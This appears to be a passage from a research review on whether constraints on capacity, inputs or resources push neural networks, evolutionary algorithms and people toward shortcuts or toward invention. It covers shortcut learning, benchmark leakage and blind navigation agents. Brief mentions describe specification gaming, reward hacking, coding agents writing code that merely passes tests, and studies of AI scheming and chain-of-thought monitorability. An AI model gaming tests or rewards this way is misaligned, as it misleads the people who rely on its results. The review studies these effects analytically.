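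Hans's admirers also had anecdotes, and some had tests. One newspaper reported that he still answered correctly in blinders. But the early blinders were so small that Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans was looking around them, and in those doubtful trials Hans was right 72% of the time. It took bigger blinders, and questioners who didn't know the answers, to show that Hans relied on visual cues from the questioner.

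*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) draws a similar lesson from twentieth-century attempts to teach apes language. It urges researchers studying whether AI systems scheme (roughly, secretly pursue their own goals) to rely less on anecdotes and to use proper control conditions. It also warns against describing behaviour in mental terms without justification, a warning that applies equally to "scheming", "creative" and "clever".

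### Inventive results from a blind process

Claim B ties workarounds to intelligence, but evolution makes it hard to infer intelligence from a single ingenious result. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks the foresight and intentions of human creativity, yet many of its products meet the standard definition of creativity.

Thompson's algorithm had no model of electronics. It copied strings of bits, recombined them and changed an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Neither this process nor the finished circuit, which can only distinguish two ranges of frequency, has general ability.

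The process also learned slowly. It tested fifty circuits in each of 5,000 generations, a total of 250,000 trials over two to three weeks, to learn one skill. That is a poor result by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, however ingenious the circuit looks. Blind variation can make up for a lack of insight with a huge number of attempts, and people who retell the story usually mention only the attempt that worked.

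Evolutionary algorithms have used the same basic method to produce circuits, lenses and tables, but in these cases people chose new ways to describe and score the candidates for each task. The method's apparent generality therefore comes at least partly from those people.

The six cases don't refute B, because a blind process can find clever workarounds even if intelligent learners find them more often or with fewer attempts. The cases don't test whether intelligent learners do, since none compares learners of different ability on the same problem.

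### Is it creativity or only search?

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, rejects the word "creative" for all such results. In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, he argues that programmers define an enormous set of possible solutions and the algorithm searches it, so the solution it finds may surprise them but was in the set from the start.

One example from the collection is a simulated six-legged robot. Its designers wanted the fastest gait for each combination of how much each foot touched the ground, including the seemingly impossible case where no foot touched it at all. In that case, the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Marks replies that the algorithm found a gait, which is what the programmers wrote it to look for.

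Robert Marks prefers the Lovelace test, proposed by the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, under which a program is creative only if it does something its programmer cannot explain. In Mind Matters' *AI Can Even Exploit Loopholes in the Code!*, Marks considers simulated creatures that somersaulted instead of walking. He points out that the simulation allowed somersaults but not flying, so the creatures never flew. IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), a notice from an engineering society, repeats his view that AI will never be creative.

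In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden says computers can produce performances that appear creative, because many modest examples already exist. Marks could accept that and still deny that the performances are truly creative.

The evolved radio is harder for him to explain away. Bird and Layzell agree with him that a simulated device can't acquire a truly new sense, because a programmer has to specify in advance every way it can interact with its surroundings. A physical circuit isn't limited in this way. Layzell decided which switches could open and close, but nobody had included radio reception as an option. The radio could still be called "in the set" because some arrangement of switches produced it, but only in the sense that every novel is in the set of possible strings of letters, and we don't deny that novelists are creative.

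The Lovelace test has a related problem. The radio passes if "account for" means predicting the result, but if it means explaining the result afterwards, a solution stops being creative once somebody understands it.

Marks is more convincing when he asks who deserves the credit. He once worked on a network for forecasting share prices, and its predictions looked astonishingly good until his team saw that it was repeating the current price as its forecast for the next hour. The team had set it to minimise error, and repeating the price was an easy way to keep the error small. "We were really gaming ourselves," he writes. Krakovna and colleagues do call such behaviour ingenious, but like Marks they blame the badly specified task, not the algorithm.

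People also contributed to the successes. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored circuits only on whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold. Evolution made progress once he measured the average voltage, so that a slightly better circuit earned a slightly better score. Some of the ingenuity in the final circuit was therefore his, and we would overestimate the algorithm if we judged it by the circuit alone.

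## Experiments that limit a neural network's capacity

Most of the reported cases lack the comparison that claim A needs. With neural networks, researchers can make that comparison directly by training networks of the same design but different sizes on the same data. They add a shortcut to the data, or choose one already there, and test each network on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

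If having too little capacity pushes networks towards shortcuts, the smallest networks should do worst on these examples. They do in some experiments, but in others the largest networks do worst, and in the biggest recent comparison size alone makes no consistent difference.

### A narrow layer and a blue square

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) limited a network's storage directly. The network had to judge from photographs of faces whether people were blonde. The researchers pasted a blue square, ten pixels wide, onto each photograph of a blonde person with a probability of 0.9. A network that looked only for the square would correctly classify everyone who wasn't blonde and about 90% of those who were.

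Yang and colleagues trained three networks in which everything had to pass through a hidden layer, called a bottleneck, of 4, 32 or 128 units. They made heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that contributed most to each network's answer. The heat was concentrated on the blue square in the 4-unit network and spread to other parts of the image in the networks with wider bottlenecks.

They also trained a second network to redraw the photographs from a classifier's hidden layer. It drew the square sharply, but the faces it drew with a square all looked much alike. The hidden layer had evidently kept the square and lost most of what distinguished those people.

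This evidence is mainly visual. The heatmaps for the three widths show a single test photograph, without figures for each network's accuracy after the square was removed. Heat on the square doesn't prove that a network would fail without it. The wide networks also still used the square. According to Yang and colleagues, extra capacity lets a network use other features in addition to the shortcut, and some of those may be spurious too.

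The true answer, like the parity, takes only one bit to store, so it is also odd that a narrow layer should favour the square at all. If the effect is real, the reason is probably that hair colour is harder to learn through so few units. Yang and colleagues add that some shortcuts, such as the whole background of a photograph, contain a lot of information. A narrow layer might not favour those.

### When larger networks do worse

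Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used the same collection of faces and the same question about hair, and got the opposite result. Their shortcut was already in the data, where few of the blonde people were men, so gender helped to predict hair colour. They measured the error rate in whichever group a network handled worst, which for large networks was blonde men.

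The narrowest version of a standard image network misclassified 25.6% of the images in the group where it did worst. When the network was made up to 96 times wider, its worst-group error rose above 60%, although its average error fell.

This depended on giving small groups extra weight in training, so that mistakes about blonde men counted as much in total as mistakes about any larger group. A small network can't memorise those men, so it has to find a rule that works for them too. A large network can go by gender for most people and memorise the exceptions, which doesn't help it classify blonde men it hasn't seen before. Under ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

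The result supports the old argument that a limit forces a learner to find general rules, but only if the training data contains exceptions to the shortcut and training penalizes errors on them. In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues found that the harm from extra size also depends on how balanced the data is. When examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it were equally common, the largest models did best. Cutting the common groups down to the size of the rare ones also worked. A large model trained on the remaining examples, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of them.

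Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary training more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using several families of image and language networks. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group, but whether they did better depended on pretraining, which is earlier training on a large general dataset. On photographs of birds, where the shortcut was a background of land or water, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size. The extra capacity seems to have helped by storing more from the pretraining data.

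In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a simplified type of network, extra parameters always help the minority. This is compatible with the result of Sagawa and colleagues because the proof assumes that the majority and the minority follow different rules, so a larger model has more room to fit both. In the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, one true rule worked for everybody, and the large models failed to use it.

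### Shrinking a network after training

Engineers often compress a network to make it cheaper to run. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied compressed versions of BERT, an early language model with 109 million parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes when the two sentences share many words.

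Du and colleagues pruned the model by deleting the connections with the smallest weights. With 60% of the connections gone, accuracy on ordinary test questions fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.4%, but on questions designed to defeat the shortcut it fell from 59.8% to 52.8%, close to the accuracy of guessing. The gap in accuracy between questions that shortcuts can solve and questions that they can't grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the connections deleted to 22.7 points with 85% deleted.

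Du and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. On the questions that defeat shortcuts, two distilled models with 66 million parameters scored 51.2% and 51.4%, while two models of the same size made without distillation scored 51.6% and 52.2%. Du and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the compression process, but these differences are so slight that most of the loss seems to come from the models' small size.

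Quantisation keeps every connection in a network but stores the weights less precisely. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) tried 16 quantisation methods on ten vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. They compared the models' accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings and in unexpected ones. With the simplest method, the relative gap between the two accuracies widened by 2.6 percentage points with 8-bit weights and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights.

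Bouguerra and colleagues trace this to rounding, which wipes out faint, detailed signals and leaves strong, coarse ones. A model can therefore lose a wolf's distinguishing features, which are often faint, and still detect the snow behind it. Quantised models coped better with blurred and noisy images, however, so losing detail isn't always bad. Rotating the network's internal signals before rounding them prevented any measurable increase in reliance on background at 8 and 6 bits, but not at 4.

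This is good evidence that taking capacity away can increase reliance on a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about learning under a limit, because the networks had already learned the shortcut and whatever they knew of the true rule before they were compressed, and compression damaged their knowledge of the rule more. Networks that compress well also don't necessarily rely on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that updating networks in large steps during training makes them both easier to compress and less dependent on shortcuts.

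### Language models of different sizes

A language model can pick up a shortcut from a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four example reviews labelled positive or negative. They added a trigger, such as an irrelevant word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to new reviews that deserved the other label.

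Larger models usually lost more accuracy. On one set of film reviews, the trigger word lowered the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by about 6 percentage points, and that of a model with 13 billion by about 21 points. But a model with 2.7 billion parameters lost less than one point on the same test, and on product reviews the trigger sentence lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy less than that of the smaller models in its family.

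In another comparison, adding the trigger word lowered the larger GPT-2 model's score by an average of 34 points and the smaller model's by one. The difference is less impressive than it looks, because the smaller model scored about 50% without the trigger. It was already guessing instead of using any pattern in the examples, so a false pattern couldn't mislead it.

Those models are now history, and more recent work shows no steady trend with size. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained three sizes of one language model further on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, came in its own sentence pattern. A model could therefore use the grammar of a sentence as a clue to the type of answer. When the researchers put facts into a pattern that belonged to another subject, accuracy collapsed:

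| Parameters | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

When Shaib and colleagues reworded the sentences but stayed within the subject, the smallest model got 53% right and the largest 84%. But the largest model also lost the most accuracy, 34 points, when the reworded sentences came from another subject. By contrast, *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that among models that reason at length before answering, larger members of a family changed their answers to match a misleading hint somewhat less often than smaller ones.

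### The largest comparison so far

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The tests included ordinary object recognition and identifying hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. In the hardest test, models had to tell city cars from country vehicles in composite pictures. Both the background and a second object could mislead them, for example when a pickup truck was shown on a city street next to a traffic light.

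The researchers first correlated size with accuracy across all the models, using accuracy on the worst group for the two shortcut tests. Because larger models often have better training data too, the researchers also made 26 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model with the same data, family and image settings.

| Test | Correlation with parameter count | Average change when only size grew | Better / worse with size |
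|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.68 | +2.6 points | 25 / 1 |
| Hair colour | 0.48 | −0.6 points | 10 / 16 |
| City and country cars | 0.05 | −4.2 points | 12 / 13 |

On hair colour, the advantage of large models disappeared once the other differences between models were removed. The average drop in accuracy on cars doesn't show that large models are worse, because accuracy rose in about as many comparisons as it fell, and some of the changes were very large. In one model family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% in the smallest model to 34.4% in the next and 50.4% in the largest. With differently worded text prompts, the correlation between size and accuracy on cars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

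Sarridis and colleagues then split the car pictures by how misleading their context was. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the second object both fitted the car, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. They infer that larger models mostly get better at using context, which helps when the context is right.

Training data mattered more consistently. Training set size correlated with accuracy on all three tests. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute that gap to filtering alone, but the two groups of models also differ in design.

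Other recent tests also found that larger models don't reliably avoid shortcuts. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) tested whether models read the arrows in software diagrams or rely on what they already know. On one task, larger models did better in one model family and worse in another. On a harder task, most of the larger open models scored lower than the smallest, which had 2 billion parameters. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real pictures and found that even the best of 15 models at the time often relied on them.

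### Whether the true rule was within reach

These experiments limited different things: the width of one layer, the width of a whole network, the number of connections, or the precision of each weight. That difference alone would cause some disagreement between their results. Geirhos and colleagues point out that what a network learns easily depends on the combination of its architecture, data, objective and training method.

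What a network of each size could learn helps explain more of the disagreement. The smallest GPT-2 model couldn't do the task at all, so it needed more capacity before a shortcut could mislead it. The pruned versions of BERT could still use overlapping words but lost some of their ability to do anything better, so they relied more on the shortcut. The narrow networks of Sagawa and colleagues could learn a decent rule for hair colour but couldn't memorise the exceptions, while wider networks could. As with the one-bit reader in the parity example, a capacity limit increases reliance on a shortcut when it rules out the true rule and leaves the shortcut available.

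*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) trains a very simple network alongside a powerful one to detect shortcuts. If the simple network does about as well, the dataset probably contains a shortcut, and the powerful network may have learned it too. The test gives a false alarm whenever the true rule is simple.

Simplicity bias can keep a network from learning the true rule even when it has the capacity to do so. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures other factors that affect what a network learns. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

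In their artificial data, one cue indicated the right label 90% of the time. A second was right less often, but the researchers could amplify it, for example to 64 times the strength of the first. The best possible classifier would also make some use of the second cue, so they counted only reliance beyond that as bias. Networks often favored the amplified cue over the more reliable one. Models that just added up their inputs showed almost no such bias, but a single hidden layer introduced it, and deeper networks showed more.

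In images, a cue can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network relied on the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. This may be one reason networks so often rely on backgrounds. Availability and reliability are hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue also becomes more available as it agrees with the label more often.

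*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can favor a shortcut even when it has more than enough capacity to compute the true rule. The label is the parity of two bits, and a third bit usually agrees with it. Four hidden units are enough to compute the parity exactly, and the networks in the proof have far more than four when the input is large. They still learn the third bit first, exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the true rule.

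If the third bit almost always agrees with the label, the trained network's answer matches that bit on nearly every example, so it gets nearly all the exceptions wrong. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the third bit were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay common, the network eventually learns the true rule, although it never forgets the shortcut.

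## Experiments that take away a neural network's inputs

Researchers have trained networks without sight, hidden most of a game's frames from them, or asked them for an answer without showing them the question. What the networks did depended largely on which cues were left and how varied the training was. Blind networks learned a general way of navigating in one experiment and memorised routes in another.

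### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a given point in a house, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. The houses were 3D scans of real buildings. An agent could move forward 25 cm, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop, and it had to stop within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

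The agents sensed only their own motion, which gave them their position and heading relative to the start. They had no camera or sense of touch. Their memory was a general-purpose network with nothing built in for making maps. They earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

The blind agents trained in 483 houses for about two billion steps. In 18 new houses, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time. A sighted agent with a depth camera reached it 94.0% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, but it took more direct routes. On a measure of path efficiency where always taking the shortest path scores 100 and a failed attempt scores 0, the blind agents scored 62.9 and the sighted agent 83.0. The comparison is rough because the sighted agent came from another study and had trained on a larger set of houses.

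Even so, 62.9 is a good score for an agent that can't see. Wijmans and colleagues compared the agent with a simple program that heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it is past. They told the program whether left or right was better each time, and it still scored only 46.

The blind agents followed walls too, although nobody had programmed them to and the reward favoured direct routes. They also learned to detect collisions without a collision sensor, probably by noticing when a step forward moved them less than usual. The researchers could tell with 98% accuracy from an agent's memory whether its last move had hit something. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96% accuracy.

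An agent with no memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it into a second blind agent and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent scored 85.0 for efficiency. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points less, so the copied memory accounted for only part of the improvement. But the agent with the copied memory cut out the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed parts of the floor the first agent never visited.

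A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memories. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used an untrained agent's memory.

The wall-following is good evidence for claim A. The second agent was just as blind as the first, but with the copied memory it rarely followed walls. This suggests that the first agent followed walls because it didn't know the layout.

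The maps are weaker evidence. Wijmans and colleagues also tried to decode floor plans from a sighted agent's memory, with mixed results. These plans overlapped the real ones slightly less than plans decoded from an untrained agent's memory did (40.1% against 42.9%), but they scored higher on another measure of accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that blindness encouraged map-building by ruling out the trivial solutions that sighted agents tend to find. That may be right, but the sighted agent also had a different network and trained on different houses. Its map might also have been sparser and harder to decode, since it could see the details when it needed them.

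### One house and one maze

Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house each, where the same coordinates always referred to the same spot. These agents learned to take paths that were almost as short as possible, and they didn't follow walls. They reached the goal 100% of the time in the house where they had trained and 0% of the time in a new one.

Agents missing the same sense therefore learned a general method in the main experiment and a brittle one in the other. The main experiment reset the coordinates at every attempt and used hundreds of houses, so memorising a route was useless. The other used a single house with fixed coordinates, where memorising routes was the best strategy.

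The single-house experiment changed both the number of houses and the coordinate system, so it can't show how much each one mattered. The fixed coordinates also made blindness less of a handicap, because an agent that had learned the house could work out where the walls were from its position alone. The number of missing sensors is therefore a poor measure of how constrained an agent's inputs are, just as a parameter count is a poor measure of how limited a network's capacity is.

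Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, removed even more information. They evolved small networks, 250 per generation, to get through a maze. Each network normally had four sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side and four for the direction of the goal. In one version they removed all eight, and in another they replaced them with a counter that worked as a clock. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reach the goal.

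| Maze | Eight sensors | Counter only | No input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11.7 | 37.8 | 96.1 |
| Hard | 153.3 | 597.4 | 1,154.7 |

The agents without sensors succeeded by memorising a sequence of moves. The constraint changed the kind of solution evolution found, but finding one took about eight times as long as it did with sensors. The counter was an extra input that gave no information about the maze, yet it helped evolution find this brittle solution because an agent could learn what to do at each moment.

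According to Herel and colleagues, the agents without sensors fail completely if they start from a slightly different place, though they give no figures. The maze and the starting point never changed during evolution, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough. The evolved program that counted its steps along a familiar trail had the same weakness.

More varied mazes would not have helped the agents with no input, because a network that receives nothing makes the same moves wherever it is. The blind agents in the houses still received the goal's location and how far they had moved, which was enough for a general method. Variety in training can favour such a method only if the remaining inputs make one possible.

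### Answering from one sentence or from the choices alone

A partial-input test hides part of each question and checks whether a model can still answer. If the model does better than chance, the visible part must contain a cue to the answer, or the question must have been in the model's training data.

In one common test, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or might or might not be true. For the best-known collection of these sentence pairs, workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained the language model BERT on the second sentences alone, and it got 72% right, about twice the accuracy of guessing. When they had three newer language models write the second sentences from the same instructions, BERT's accuracy rose to between 86% and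 96%.

The cues were often single words. In the human-written collection, 93% of the sentences containing "Nobody" were contradictions. GPT-4 often contradicted captions by putting people in a swimming pool, and "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in its sentences. The writers created these cues, which are present whether or not anyone hides the first sentence.

If the data contain no such cue, hiding a sentence just makes the model fail. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a similar test about Southeast Asian cultures, two models scored between 76% and 88% with both sentences. With only the second sentence, they scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

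Multiple-choice tests also leak answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose the right answer without seeing the question.

| Test | Guessing | Trained on the choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (image also hidden) | 10% | 51% |

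MMLU-Pro adds wrong answers written by a language model to make MMLU harder. Chandak and colleagues think these choices make the right answer easier to spot. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted without training. Much of its success therefore came from training on the cues. Prompting alone can miss cues that training would find. For example, without the question, models that were only prompted did worse on other researchers' cleaned-up version of a test called HellaSwag than on the original. After training, the small model scored 93% on the cleaned-up version and 87% on the original.

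More capable models can sometimes infer a missing question from its answer choices. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 language models only the choices and told them to use any strategy necessary. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question.

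When a model guessed the question before answering, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if its answer was correct and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

This is the partial-input result closest to claim A. Reconstructing a missing question is a real workaround, and a model that can read the question doesn't need to do it. But the models were using abilities they already had, and the experiment doesn't show that training with questions missing would make them more inventive.

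### Answering without the picture

Tests of models that take both pictures and text have similar flaws. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six such tests without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that a slightly later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 58–64% of the questions on three video tests correctly without the videos.

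*MMGist* (2026) traces such results mainly to questions whose wording makes only one answer plausible and questions that can be answered from general knowledge. On a widely used test about diagrams, its text-only models answered 66.7% of the questions correctly. In the most extreme example, from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. On other tasks in the same study, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points.

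Test-makers can also introduce cues when they test whether a model will admit that a question has no answer. The makers of one such test produced the unanswerable questions by removing options or using stock phrases. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that the text alone was enough to separate these from the answerable questions perfectly or almost perfectly. On the paper's own set of questions, which its makers checked for such cues, a classifier that read only the question did no better than chance.

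Models usually fail without the image when the questions contain few cues to the answer. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Models given only the text scored 11.5–33% on two older sets of questions about medical scans, but 2–10% on the open-ended questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which has far fewer textual cues.

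In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues did remove inputs during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have found strong patterns in the questions. To know whether the missing X-rays helped it find them, we would need to compare it with a matching model trained on the same questions with the X-rays.

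The models' behaviour also depended on whether they were told the image was missing. If they weren't told, they often described an image anyway, including injuries and diseases. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model uses more of the hidden patterns when it behaves as if the image were there, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

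They also tried to clean three of the tests by deleting every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of the questions. The deletions overstate the problem because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Two of the tests offer five choices per question, and if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of those questions.

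### Whether a model uses the cue when nothing is missing

These tests show that a cue was available, but none shows that missing information made a model invent a hack. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that receives the whole question doesn't necessarily use the cue.

*JustLogic* (2025), a test of logical deduction, measures how much models rely on such a cue when they have the whole question. A simple classifier that saw the statement to be judged but not the premises got 63.2% right. When the researchers rescored the models that had the whole question on items where the cue couldn't help, weaker models lost a lot of accuracy and the strongest lost very little. GPT-5.5's lead over an older model, Llama 3 70B, grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points.

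In this case, the more capable model relied less on the shortcut. *Chimera* (2025) replaced pictures with blank images and also found a slight trend toward larger models depending less on the text. That test is less direct, because a model may use the text cue only when it has no picture.

### When hiding observations improves what a network learns

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, varied how much an agent could observe and kept everything else the same. The agent controlled a simulated cart that had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. At each step, the agent saw the true state of the cart with a fixed probability. Otherwise, it saw a substitute that a second network produced from the previous observation and action, and the agent couldn't tell whether what it saw was real or substituted.

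Both networks learned only from how well the agent did the task, so the second network got no reward for accurate predictions. The agent could still swing up and balance the pole when only 10% of its observations were real, and it succeeded about half the time with 5%. In a car-racing game, it could still drive with 70% of the frames hidden.

To check whether the second network had learned how the cart behaves, the researchers then trained new agents entirely on its output and tested them on the real cart. This worked best if the original agent had seen about 3–5% of the true observations. If the original agent had seen most of them, it didn't need the second network, which therefore never learned to predict. The racing game produced another inverted U, with the second network most useful to a new driver when the original agent had seen about 40% of the frames, and less useful when it had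 seen many more or many fewer.

The scarcity caused the second network to learn to do something nobody had directly trained it to do. But Freeman and colleagues had built that network into the agent, so the agent already had a component that could learn the workaround. The agent in the house experiment, by contrast, had no component designed for making maps.

Hiding observations also didn't make the agents better at the task. Freeman and colleagues expected it to make them worse, and in the racing game the second network became most useful at roughly the point where the agent's driving began to get worse. The predictions were only as accurate as the task required, and one agent trained on them learned to balance the pole at a slant. These agents had no faulty reward to exploit, so the experiment can't show whether limited or noisy observations lead to reward hacking.

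### When an extra input supplies the shortcut

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the network can see the dashboard, it may learn to brake only when the light is on, because the light predicts the human driver's braking very well. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network never brakes. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to use its view of the road to decide when to brake.

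They tested the idea on five simple control tasks and video games, including Pong. Networks of the same design learned from the same demonstrations, but some also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action helped predict the next one.

Both kinds of network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't trained on. In Pong, the networks with the extra number even predicted slightly better. But when the networks played for themselves, those with the extra number needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

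De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's experiment in which networks learned to drive in a realistic video game. Networks that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. Networks without it drove nearly twice as far and averaged 1.3 interventions, compared with 2.9 for those with it.

For shortcuts, the results of these experiments are the opposite of what claim A implies. The network with more information took the shortcut, and removing an input prevented it. Hiding the tests from a coding agent can likewise prevent it from writing code that merely passes them.

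But the car's recent path also contains information that a good driver would use, such as the car's speed, so deleting it can make the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues therefore looked for a way to find which inputs to ignore. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tested it with different subsets on the task itself and kept the subset that earned the most reward. On two of the control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. Randomly hiding inputs during training, without then choosing among them, helped much less.

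*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot. When its network received every input, the robot succeeded only 2% of the time. The researchers blame both the large amount of irrelevant data and the network's having had little practice with all its inputs switched on. Because of that lack of practice, the 2% probably exaggerates the harm from extra information.

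## Experiments on people and animals given fewer resources

De Haan and colleagues trained networks to play Pong by imitating an expert. The networks needed fewer demonstrations when they couldn't see the expert's previous move, which was too convenient a cue. Psychologists have a similar explanation for why constraints might make people more creative. People who are free to do anything tend to settle for the first familiar idea, which is called following the path of least resistance. If a constraint blocks that idea, they have to look for another.

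Experiments with toys, greeting cards and a candle have tested whether constraints make people more creative. Constraints clearly helped in some of the experiments, but mainly when they dictated what people had to produce. Claim A depends on people inventing more when they have less to work with, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Three kinds of constraint and an inverted U

Acar and colleagues narrowed 3,901 publications from leading management journals down to their 145 studies. They sort constraints by the part of the work each one restricts, and explain how each kind could both help and hurt.

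| Constraint on | Example | How some of it may help | How too much may hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A small budget or a tight deadline | It presents a challenge and prompts new uses for what is at hand | People lack the means to experiment and stop trying |
| Process | Rules for brainstorming | People share ideas more easily | People lose autonomy and chance encounters |
| Output | A cap on a factory's emissions | It rules out the obvious answer | Few elements remain to combine |

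Studies disagree about whether limited resources make firms more innovative. Firms with spare money and staff spend more on research, apply for more patents and launch more products. But some studies find that spare resources discourage exploration, and several large surveys link scarce resources to greater innovation. Such surveys can miss the firms that scarcity put out of business. A firm's budget may also be partly a result of its inventiveness.

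The inverted U is meant to reconcile these results. People grow complacent with too few constraints, rise to the challenge with a moderate number, and give up with too many. Several studies have found this pattern for firms' spare resources and for time pressure on employees. For output constraints, the only evidence for it comes from qualitative case studies.

The inverted U is hard to refute because it can explain almost any result after the fact, by calling a constraint moderate if it helped and excessive if it hurt. Acar and colleagues also propose that the peak moves depending on whether people see the constraint as a challenge or as an attempt to control them, which makes the theory even harder to refute. A good test would require predicting where the peak will be. *The blank page*, a dissertation, at least looked for the curve directly. It varied the instructions for a written product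 design task in a laboratory and found a curved relationship between constraint and creativity.

Researchers also disagree about what a constraint is. Acar and colleagues define it as an externally imposed factor that limits creativity or innovation. Taken literally, this definition rules out constraints that help creativity or innovation. Acar and colleagues treat a required theme as a constraint on output, whereas *The Ins and Outs of the Constraint-Creativity Relationship*, a study of designers, treats it as a constraint on inputs.

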